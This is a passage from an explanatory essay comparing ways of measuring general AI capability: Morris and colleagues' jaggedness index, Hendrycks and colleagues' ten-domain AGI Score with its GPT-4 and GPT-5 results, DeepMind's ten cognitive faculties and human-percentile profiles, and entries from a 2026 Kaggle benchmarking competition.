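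The lead author, Morris, has returned to the problem of uneven abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how jagged, or uneven, a model's abilities are. Dan Altman works at DeepMind and is not OpenAI's Sam Altman. Morris and colleagues present the work as their own opinion, not DeepMind policy.

For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores vary:

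z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Scores are capped, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result does not dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks. The index is zero if the model has the same z-score on every task, even if that score is low.

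The example uses the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. People average 6.24 on AIME 2025, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

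The newer model is better at both tasks and also smoother, because it improved more on the puzzles. Two tasks can't describe a whole model, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The mathematics score also compares the model with experts, while the puzzle score compares it with people more generally. Jaggedness, like the levels, depends on the comparison group. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index from 1.50 to about 2.0.

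The 2026 paper also discusses whether the list of abilities should come from psychology, from practical skills such as writing and coding, or from what people use AI for. Psychological categories are few enough to show in a simple chart, but nobody has established that they predict a model's performance in real work. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. Data on actual use would help policymakers, but it only becomes available after people have adopted the systems.

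Morris and colleagues now describe a model's AGI level as the "floor" of its general capabilities, with stronger abilities rising above it as spikes. Taken literally, a floor is the lowest result, so a system would have to reach the level on every task, a much stricter rule than "most tasks". In the two-task example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's level would be limited by its puzzle score, which is below the human average, however good its mathematics is. But Morris and colleagues also allow for "valleys" of lower performance alongside the floor, so they may mean something closer to a typical level. They still don't specify the pass mark that the 2023 paper left open.

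The spikes also make the levels a less reliable guide to consequences. In 2023, Morris and colleagues expected Expert AGI to cause economic disruption as AI replaced workers in more and more industries. The 2026 paper suggests that a system with a floor at perhaps the Competent level could already replace workers in some sectors if its spikes matched the work. It also suggests that large effects are less likely with a floor at Emerging, even if the system is excellent at mathematics, because most useful work also needs some memory and planning.

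## The ten-domain AGI Score of Hendrycks and co-authors

Levels of AGI set thresholds but did not list tasks. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition that lists dozens of specific tasks, each worth a stated number of points. To count as AGI, a system must at least match a well-educated adult in the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its cognitive skills. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the 2023 claim that AGI was already here. They took their categories from a theory of human intelligence.

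### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test scores. Nearly all these correlations are positive, but some are stronger than others. For example, a person's vocabulary score usually predicts their reading score better than it predicts how well they solve mazes.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that tries to explain such patterns with a small number of underlying factors. In the simplest case there is one factor, and a person's score on a test depends partly on that factor and partly on things peculiar to the test:

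test score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading shows how strongly the test reflects the factor. If the scores are standardised and two tests share only this factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, reading 0.7 and mazes 0.5. Vocabulary and reading should then correlate at 0.56, and vocabulary and mazes at 0.40. If vocabulary and reading actually correlate at 0.75, one factor can't account for it, so the analyst adds a narrower factor that only the language tests share.

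Psychologists who do this with large collections of tests find a hierarchy of abilities, which CHC theory divides into three strata. The bottom stratum contains narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) and spatial scanning. Narrow abilities that rise and fall together form the broad abilities of the middle stratum, such as visual processing. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the top stratum is a general factor, *g*, that accounts for what they share.

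The American psychologist John Carroll published his version in 1993 after re-analysing more than 460 datasets. *Giftedness*, a critical analysis of theories of exceptional ability, counts eight broad abilities and over 70 narrow ones in Carroll's version, and 16 broad abilities in a later update of CHC theory. Anyone who borrows categories from the theory therefore has to choose a version and decide how much of it to keep.

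Although the theory has a joint name, John Horn and John Carroll disagreed about *g*, the general factor of intelligence. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, explains that the test developer Richard Woodcock arranged the label in 1999 because people working on two intelligence tests needed a common name for the ideas behind them. Horn, who had extended Raymond Cattell's model, rejected *g* as a statistical abstraction. Carroll thought it might reflect something real in the brain, though he admitted that nobody had proved this. McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition, now prefers to speak of CHC theories in the plural.

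The disagreement over *g* matters little for the AGI Score, because testers add up points without estimating a general factor. Some psychologists also doubt the broad abilities themselves, and those doubts would matter more.

### From broad abilities to ten domains

Eight of the ten domains each correspond to one broad ability in CHC theory, while General Knowledge and Speed each combine several. General Knowledge covers the knowledge that most educated people share and knowledge of particular subjects. Speed covers the speed of simple mental work, reaction time and, to a lesser extent, the speed of movement.

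Three of the ten domains cover memory, one for working memory and two for long-term memory. Older versions of CHC theory had a single broad ability for long-term memory, but a recent revision split it into storing new information and retrieving stored information. Since every domain counts equally, the split roughly doubles the share of the AGI Score that depends on long-term memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. The categories psychologists have proposed for body movement, touch and smell therefore have no domain of their own. Emotional intelligence, another proposed addition to CHC theory, also has no domain of its own. Social skills appear within other domains: understanding how people feel comes under common sense, reading facial expressions under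 vision, and working out what others believe under reasoning.

The definition does not perfectly separate mental from physical abilities. It includes vision and hearing, although they too depend on sensors, and one of its speed tasks is moving a mouse pointer. The system may use a virtual mouse, so it doesn't need a hand, but the task's nearest equivalent in CHC theory is the speed of physical movement.

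Aguilera Briones distinguishes the independent origin of CHC theory from the later decisions about how to adapt tests for AI, weight them and certify the result. Fixing the ten domains in advance is a safeguard because nobody can drop a domain to help a favoured model without openly revising the definition. Psychology gives less support to the later decisions. The appendices name no narrow CHC ability for theory of mind, planning, adaptation, the quality of a synthetic voice or the avoidance of invented facts. These items, which together are worth 11 points, may be sensible to test, but a century of research on human test scores provides little evidence for including them.

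### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each domain is worth ten points, and each point is 1% of the AGI Score.

| Domain | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and Writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, correct English | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical Ability | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
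| On-the-Spot Reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working Memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual Processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
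| Auditory Processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other seven domains. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the strong results to the abundant training data in those three domains. They regard the low scores elsewhere as gaps in basic mental machinery, perhaps most seriously in long-term memory storage.

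A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. A system that handles only text loses at least 30 of the 100 points: 20 for vision and hearing, 8 for the parts of working memory that use sounds or images, and 2 for visual reasoning puzzles. This makes the score a poor guide to how well such a system thinks in text. A well-educated adult who has been blind from birth would lose many of the same points, but that would not show that the person lacked general intelligence.

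Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58% in the first version of the paper, but they give 57%, the sum of the ten domain scores, in the current version and on the project's website. The current version contains no explanation of the change. Many individual abilities are worth one point, so a different judgement on one of them would be enough to account for it.

### On-the-Spot Reasoning, item by item

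This domain tests whether a system can solve problems that require more than habit or memory. It corresponds to fluid reasoning in CHC theory. GPT-4 scored zero on all five abilities in this domain.

| Ability | Points available | What earns them | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | A high percentile on two private sets of Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a pattern | 2 |
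| Theory of mind | 2 | At least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, two sets of questions about what people know and believe | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | At least 90% on Natural Plan and on the BlocksWorld part of PlanBench | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 |

The deduction questions require several logical steps. In one, Mark spent last night either at the gym or visiting his teacher. He would visit only if he had an appointment, and he had none, so he went to the gym. If he had driven, he would not have gone to the gym, so he can't have driven. The theory-of-mind questions are about the difference between what is true and what someone could know. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

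One planning problem describes a 14-day trip with 7 days in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest. The stays add up to 16 days, so each travel day must count towards two cities. The only direct flights are between London and the other two cities, which puts London in the middle. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, so Bucharest comes last. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

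GPT-5 did not earn the point for the card-sorting test, in which the test-taker has to work out the sorting rule after being told only whether each choice was right or wrong. The rule changes without warning, so the test-taker has to notice the change, abandon the old rule and look for a new one.

Induction has the most complicated marking scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues present each Raven's puzzle both as a picture and as a verbal description, and each form is worth up to two points. On each form, a system gets no points if its average percentile compared with people is below 50, one point if it is between 50 and 90, and two points if it is 90 or above. GPT-5 got two of the four points, but the published table gives only the total. It could have earned both points on the verbal form, which would suggest a problem with seeing the pattern, or one point on each form, which would suggest a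 problem with reasoning about it.

The deduction and card-sorting thresholds are sufficient, so a system that reaches them earns the points unless further checks suggest that it memorised the answers or fails when the questions change slightly. The theory-of-mind and planning thresholds are only necessary. A system must reach them to earn the points, but the tester still has to decide whether a system that does so deserves the points.

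Psychologists give fluid reasoning special importance because people who do well on it tend to do well on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation may not hold for AI systems, so they don't treat Raven's matrices as a measure of a system's overall intelligence. Because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine, they give reasoning the same 10% as every other domain, which is a reasonable response to uncertainty. They therefore use CHC theory mainly as a list of abilities, without assuming that the relations between those abilities carry over to machines.

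### Long-Term Memory Storage, item by item

Both models scored zero on all nine tasks in this domain. The tasks fall into three groups: associative memory, which links unrelated pieces of information; meaningful memory, which retains the gist of events and stories; and verbatim memory, which retains exact details.

| Group | Task | Points available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Linking across senses | 2 | Name a person from a face or voice presented 48 hours earlier |
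| Associative | Following preferences | 1 | Keep using a comma style that the user asked for a week ago, without a reminder |
| Associative | Learning a procedure | 1 | Clean a dataset by a method taught a week ago |
| Meaningful | Remembering a story | 1 | Answer questions about the plot of a new 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Remembering a film | 1 | Explain the characters' motives |
| Meaningful | Remembering events | 1 | Say which of two topics the user raised first |
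| Verbatim | Repeating a short sequence | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof |
| Verbatim | Recalling a set | 1 | List 10 to 20 words from an earlier session |
| Verbatim | Recalling a design | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

After giving the system the information, the tester must start a new session to ask the questions. Otherwise the system could look back at the earlier text, and the questions would test working memory. External tools such as internet search must be off. The appendix doesn't say whether a chat product's saved notes about its user count as an external tool.

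These conditions explain why the zeros are so uniform. A language model's internal settings, or weights, normally stay the same while people use it, so it starts each new session with no memory of the last. It may answer questions about a story well in one session but be unable, in a new session two days later, to say that it has read one.

Unlike the reasoning domain, this one has no standard datasets, and most of its tasks have no numerical threshold. The clearest exception is set recall, where the system must name at least 90% of the words it saw, and at least 90% of the words it names must be ones it saw. For the story, the tester judges whether the answers show that the system understood the main events, motives and themes.

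This vagueness hardly matters for a system that remembers nothing, because any sensible tester would give it zero. It will matter more when systems remember some things and lose others. The delays are also hard to translate from people to machines. The appendix specifies "48 hours' worth of experiences" for many tasks, but not how much text, sound or video a model must process to match that. A tester who fills the delay with a few short conversations will set a much easier test than one who fills it with hundreds.

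### A definition graded by hand

The definition is a set of tasks graded by hand rather than a dataset, and some tasks require much more judgment from the grader than others. Some points depend on familiar exams. A system can earn the science points with the top mark on American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit, and it needs proficiency in only two of physics, chemistry and biology for full marks. A score of four out of six on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study, earns all three writing points.

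Other points depend on datasets. A system that solves more than 95% of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, gets full marks for arithmetic. For musical judgement, the paper gives only example questions, such as which of two piano notes is higher or which chord clashes more, so the tester decides how many questions to ask and how many the system must get right.

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of relying on datasets alone. Developers may train a model on questions very similar to a test's, so they advise testers to rephrase questions or write new ones of the same kind. They also warn that a dataset may cover only part of an ability, so they usually treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient. They expect different people to publish different AGI Scores for the same system, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

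That freedom makes the definition harder to game, but it also makes small differences between totals hard to interpret. The marking rules add to the difficulty because many of them move in steps:

- Avoiding invented facts is worth four points. To earn them, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using tools. There is no partial credit, so an improvement from 6% to 4% could raise the total by four points.
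- Visual perception is also worth four points. A system that is proficient at one of the five tasks gets two points, and it gets all four only when it is proficient at every task. Progress from one task to four therefore earns nothing.
- Visual reasoning is worth two points, which a system earns only if it is proficient at everything from mentally rotating shapes to reading charts.

A model can therefore improve considerably without gaining a point, or gain several points from a small improvement. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning because it didn't pass the whole set, but it may still be able to reason about images to some extent.

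Aguilera Briones identifies another gap in the definition, which leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. Most of the tasks are questions, so a system could get nearly all the points without taking the initiative. The task on user preferences is an exception, because the system must apply a rule without a reminder. Two testers could agree on how to grade every answer and still disagree about whether a system that only responds to requests has the versatility of an adult.

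### The missing human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with well-educated adults, but they report no results from a sample of such adults taking the tests. For some tasks, they use human figures from existing work, such as the 86% on logic questions and the two thresholds for theory of mind. For speech recognition, they use human error rates of 5.83% on clear recordings and 12.69% on noisy ones. The Raven's percentiles also compare the system with a human population. These figures come from different groups of people, and nobody in the paper takes all ten sets of tests.

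Other tasks have a human standard but no figure. A system earns a speed point if it is at least as quick as the average well-educated adult, and most of the points for fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, have a similar rule. The appendices don't say how quick that adult is or how many uses they would list, so a careful tester would first have to find out. The exact figure doesn't matter for some tasks because a computer is so much faster than any person, but it could decide whether a system earns the point for tasks like sketching or reacting to a flash in a video.

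Without a human sample, there is also no evidence that a well-educated adult would score 100%, and several of the thresholds make this unlikely. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile of the comparison population. The top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among those who take it. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry as well as multivariable calculus, which many graduates have never studied. Most people would probably struggle to recall 18 of 20 words two days later.

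Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, not simply someone with a college degree. This is a much higher standard than their one-sentence definition suggests. Many educated adults may be able to do any given task, but far fewer will be able to do all of them.

The missing human comparison also affects how to interpret GPT-5's score. A score of 57% means the model earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that it has 57% of a person's intelligence. If typical well-educated adults scored 80, the model would be 23 points behind them, not 43. Those adults would also score lower than GPT-5 on knowledge and mathematics and much higher on memory and vision. Testing even a modest sample of adults on the full set would make the score considerably more informative.

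### Capability contortions

People use language models for long projects despite the models' scores of zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to work around a weakness in another. They think such workarounds can make a system look more general than it is.

The first is using a very large context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, instead of long-term memory. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a conversation so that the model doesn't need to remember it from an earlier session. Hendrycks and co-authors argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real memory might be a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

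The second is the use of search to make up for unreliable recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This can reduce invented facts, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it conceals the model's continued inability to reliably retrieve what it learned in training. They think it also conceals the lack of a lasting record of the model's own experiences that it can update, such as a month of working with someone.

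This argument explains many of their testing rules. They want to know whether a system has each underlying ability, so they turn off search when they test for invented facts and start a new session when they test memory. By contrast, the first principle of Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. By that principle, a system that reliably remembers a project by rereading its files has solved the problem.

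The disagreement is partly empirical. If rereading becomes slow, expensive and unreliable as a project grows, the missing memory will eventually hurt performance, and both sides will count it as a weakness. If rereading still works after months, it is harder to say what the system lacks. People also write things down because their memories are limited, and nobody thinks less of an engineer for checking the manual. But an engineer who had to reread every document each morning would be much less useful, and Hendrycks and colleagues have something closer to this in mind.

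Hendrycks and co-authors don't exclude search consistently. They require it for questions about current affairs, such as who is president of the United States, because a model with fixed knowledge can't otherwise know about events after its training. This is sensible in practice, but it means that one point of the AGI Score depends on the kind of workaround that other parts of the definition exclude.

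### The limits they acknowledge

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive. It leaves out, for instance, the bodily skill that the psychologist Howard Gardner included in his theory of multiple intelligences, and the knowledge tests can sample only some subjects. The examples are also in English and assume a particular culture. The popular-culture examples, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as centred on the United States, include a question that uses the opening of the song *White Christmas*. A well-educated adult from another country might do badly on such questions for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and the researchers suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

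The ten domains also overlap. Solving an advanced mathematics problem takes reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and following a film takes vision, hearing and working memory. One weakness can therefore lower a model's scores in several domains. For example, a model that sees poorly will lose points for vision, for visual working memory and for the picture form of the Raven's puzzles, which belong to three different domains.

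The AGI Score also does not measure how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and one that can do all the work of developing its successor. A system could be capable of such cyberattacks and still score zero for long-term memory. A score of 100% would therefore be the wrong threshold for governments to use in deciding when to take precautions.

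In October 2025, Hendrycks and co-authors thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, citing unsolved problems such as invented facts and continual learning. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. This comparison fits uneasily with adding up points, since an engine missing one essential part won't run even if every other part is perfect. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) also doubts that a system unable to retain new information could be called generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere.

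Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing a system's cognitive profile as well as its AGI Score. In the abstract, they mention the uneven profile and call memory storage a critical deficit, but they give only the total scores, 27% and 57%.

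## DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties

Hendrycks and colleagues used a well-educated adult as their standard but never gave their tests to a sample of such adults. Five months later, in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that made a human sample central. It also listed the required abilities, which Levels of AGI had not done. Three of its thirteen authors, Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on Levels of AGI.

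The new framework consists of a list of abilities that an AGI should be able to match, a procedure for testing them and a way of presenting the results. It does not set a pass mark for AGI.

### The list

A faculty is a broad mental ability, such as memory. Eight of the ten are basic, and two are composites that use several basic faculties.

| Faculty | Definition | One ability it includes |
|---|---|---|
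| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the environment | Recognising objects |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Controlling intonation |
| Attention | Focusing on particular sights, thoughts or demands of a task | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction | Learning by watching others |
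| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering the order of events |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles | Finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Noticing one's own errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain | Proposing scientific hypotheses |
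| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Negotiating |

Some of the faculties need extra rules when applied to machines. Language models receive text directly rather than by sight, so Burnell and colleagues treat text as a separate kind of perception. They think an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it. They also say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They don't make a similar exception for generation, which includes controlling a body or a robot, so testers would have to decide whether to lower a chatbot's score for having neither.

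Social cognition includes deception and persuasion, although the researchers note that both could be harmful. A model trained never to deceive might do badly on a deception task because it refuses to take part. The framework separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, so testers would need a way to tell refusal from inability.

### Memory in detail

The appendix divides each faculty into narrower abilities. Memory has five.

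| Ability | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Keep track of facts, from common sense about causes and physical objects to specialist subjects such as law and medicine |
| Episodic memory | Keep track of particular events, including what they looked or sounded like, their order and where things were |
| Procedural memory | Retain the patterns of action that a skill requires |
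| Prospective memory | Remember to do something when a cue arises, such as buying milk on reaching the shop |
| Forgetting | Remove information that is outdated, wrong or irrelevant |

The required abilities include forgetting. A system that never discards anything will have more and more useless material to search through.

Burnell and colleagues don't divide memory into short-term and long-term because that division describes how the human brain stores information, and a machine may store it differently. They place working memory under executive functions but explain that it also depends on attention and sometimes on reasoning.

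Memory is hard to separate from learning, since a system can only remember what it has learned. The researchers suggest telling the two apart by how a system fails. The fault is in learning if the system can recall old facts but can't update them, and in memory if it takes in a new fact but later loses it.

### Where the list comes from

Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which study the mind through experiments, brain imaging, computer models and patients with brain damage. Research on patients is useful because an injury sometimes removes one ability and leaves another intact. The appendix separates low-level vision, such as detecting edges, from high-level vision, such as recognising objects, partly because of evidence that a person can lose one and keep the other.

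The paper cites research for most of the individual abilities but gives no procedure for deriving exactly ten groups from it. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and several entries could have gone in other groups. According to the appendix, psychologists often class the control of attention as an executive function, and knowledge of one's own abilities could count as ordinary world knowledge.

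The researchers call the list a starting point, and they treat the idea that it covers general intelligence as a hypothesis. Psychologists still disagree about how human cognition works, and some parts of human cognition may not matter in machines. AI systems also have abilities that people lack, such as producing an image directly or perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A list based on people has no obvious place for these abilities, and the researchers expect to revise it.

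### The three-stage protocol

The first stage is to give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, because a failure on a task that needs several abilities doesn't show which one was missing. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers and their models have never seen them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.

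Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks to vary in difficulty and format. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems fail at some things that people find easy. The format should vary because quirks of presentation can raise or lower scores. For example, a multiple-choice test would overstate the ability of a system that reasons well only when it can choose from listed answers.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least completed upper secondary school, equivalent to high school in the United States. The researchers want a wide range of people, but they also want to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge learned in school. They don't say which country or countries the sample should represent, though this would affect results on tasks that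 depend on language, culture or the school curriculum.

This comparison group is easier to beat at specialist skills, such as understanding code, than the skilled adults in Levels of AGI.

The researchers say that people and systems should work under the same conditions, but they don't say how much time the people should have. The time limit could matter a great deal, since many people would do better on a hard reasoning task with an hour than with two minutes.

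The third stage turns the results into a cognitive profile. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. A system that outperforms 700 out of 1,000 people at reasoning is at the 70th percentile for reasoning. The profile shows all ten percentiles side by side.

Burnell and colleagues say testers should also report how uncertain each result is. A badly written prompt can make a system look worse than it is. A test may lack construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is named after. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt is weak evidence, especially on tasks with many steps.

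### Why there is no total, and no place for speed

The ten faculties have no weights because their scores aren't added together. A total would hide the differences that the profile is meant to show. There is also little basis for choosing weights. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan would struggle with long projects, and that one with poor social understanding would struggle with complicated dealings with people. But they say researchers have yet to demonstrate these links or establish how much each faculty matters in practice.

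This removes only the weights between faculties. Testers still have to combine the results of many tasks into a single score for each faculty, such as memory or attention. The simplest method is to pool the results. The researchers don't settle on a method, but they think a more sophisticated one might work better, such as item-response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together.

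Averaging results within a faculty could hide the kind of weakness that the profile should reveal. Suppose a language model is at the 99th percentile for world knowledge and the 1st for remembering events. If testers average the two percentiles, the model gets 50 for memory and looks average. Publishing the narrower results as well would solve this, but would make the profile much longer.

Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure response time for every faculty, since a self-driving car, for example, has to notice a hazard in time to avoid it. They also point out that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, a difference the profile itself would not show.

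DeepMind's list does not include creativity as a separate faculty. People often define creativity as producing work that is new and good, but judgements of what is good are subjective and differ between fields. The list includes some of the abilities creativity requires, such as switching between ways of thinking, but no overall measure of creativity.

### Beating the median ten times

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. In the first, a system scores below the human median in at least one faculty, which they say shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". In the second, it scores above the median in all ten faculties, so they expect it to do well in many real situations. In the third, it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample.

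The second profile sounds like a description of an average person, but very few people would have it. Half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, so that a person's rank in one gave no clue to their rank in another, the share of people above the median in all ten would be:

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

In reality, people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, which raises the share. The paper gives no correlations between the ten faculties, so the size of the effect is unknown. The table below shows the effect if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had the same correlation.

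| Correlation between each pair of faculties | People above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | about 4% |
| 0.5 | about 9% |
| 0.7 | about 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

If the scores correlate at 0.5, the chance that a person is above the median on all ten faculties is exactly one in eleven. Two scores correlate at 0.5 when half of the variation in each comes from something they share. Each of a person's ten scores can therefore be treated as the sum of two numbers, one shared by all ten faculties and one specific to that faculty, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The person is above every median only if the shared number plus the lowest of the ten specific numbers is greater than zero. Because the curve is symmetric, this is as likely as one particular number being the largest of eleven random draws, which happens one time in eleven.

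The faculties also overlap, which may raise some of the correlations. Problem solving, for instance, relies heavily on planning and reasoning. But even with correlations of 0.7, more than four in five people would be below the median in at least one faculty.

An average person is above the median in some faculties and below it in others, so being above it in all of them is a much stricter standard than being average. If the correlations were 0.5, about 91% of the human sample would have the "significant cognitive weaknesses" of the first profile. That phrase seems wrong for someone at the 49th percentile in attention and above the median in everything else, and much better suited to a system near the bottom of the human range.

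A lower bar would come closer to what a typical person can do. If the faculties were independent, half of all people would be above roughly the 7th percentile in all ten. With correlations of 0.5, that threshold would rise to roughly the 14th percentile.

The same arithmetic applies to beating the median. Burnell and colleagues say that a system with the second profile can match at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it isn't the same 50% each time. If the correlations were 0.5, a system just above every median would outperform only about 9% of people in all ten faculties, and most of the others would outperform it in at least one.

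There is a reasonable case for the stricter standard. People tend to choose work that suits them, and someone with a poor memory for faces can avoid jobs that depend on it. But a company may use the same AI system in thousands of different jobs, where any weakness will matter to somebody. This is an argument for requiring more of a machine than of a typical person, though, and a system that failed to meet the standard could still be as general as most people.

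The third profile would be difficult to establish. In a sample of 1,000, only ten people are above the 99th percentile in a given faculty, so the threshold depends on how those ten happened to perform. The researchers say such a result would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

### The Kaggle competition

All the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Profiling a real system requires tests that mostly didn't exist in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues considered existing tests useful for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but found large gaps elsewhere. Many of the good tests were also public, so models might have trained on the answers.

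DeepMind tried to fill some of the gaps with a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited tests of the five faculties where they thought the gap was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition was open from 17 March to 16 April 2026. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 each for the best two entries on every faculty and $25,000 each for the best four overall.

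One of the four overall winners was GAUGE, a test of metacognition. According to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation, GAUGE tests whether a model can identify when it is uncertain and whether it then declines to answer. A model may report low confidence and still answer. The winners tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but the press release contains no scores.

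*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by a winner of a prize for executive functions, describes a way to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to report it. The tester offers the model a bet in which, for example, a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer scores zero. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering gains points on average only when *p* > 3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 75%. The model's choice to answer or decline therefore gives some evidence of whether its confidence is above 75%, provided that it is trying to maximise its average score.

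The prize-winning entry, Turn Bench, uses two kinds of simple game. In one, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm to produce them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It described this as a critical mistake, but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In the other game, the player has to find out by trial which creatures beat which. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn but wasted many turns checking worse ones.

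These failures look like poor cognitive flexibility, and the games seem well chosen to reveal it. However, the human comparison group had five people, who all found the creature battles trivial. Their results suggest a gap between people and some models, but the group is too small to calculate percentiles. The designer also doubts that a good score would carry over to practical work, and points out that a different prompt might have produced a different score.

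*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry on executive functions and gives scores for some leading models of the time. The models had to draw up staff rotas with between 105 and 3,360 slots. Software calculated the best possible rota, and each model received a score out of 100 for how well its rota compared.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
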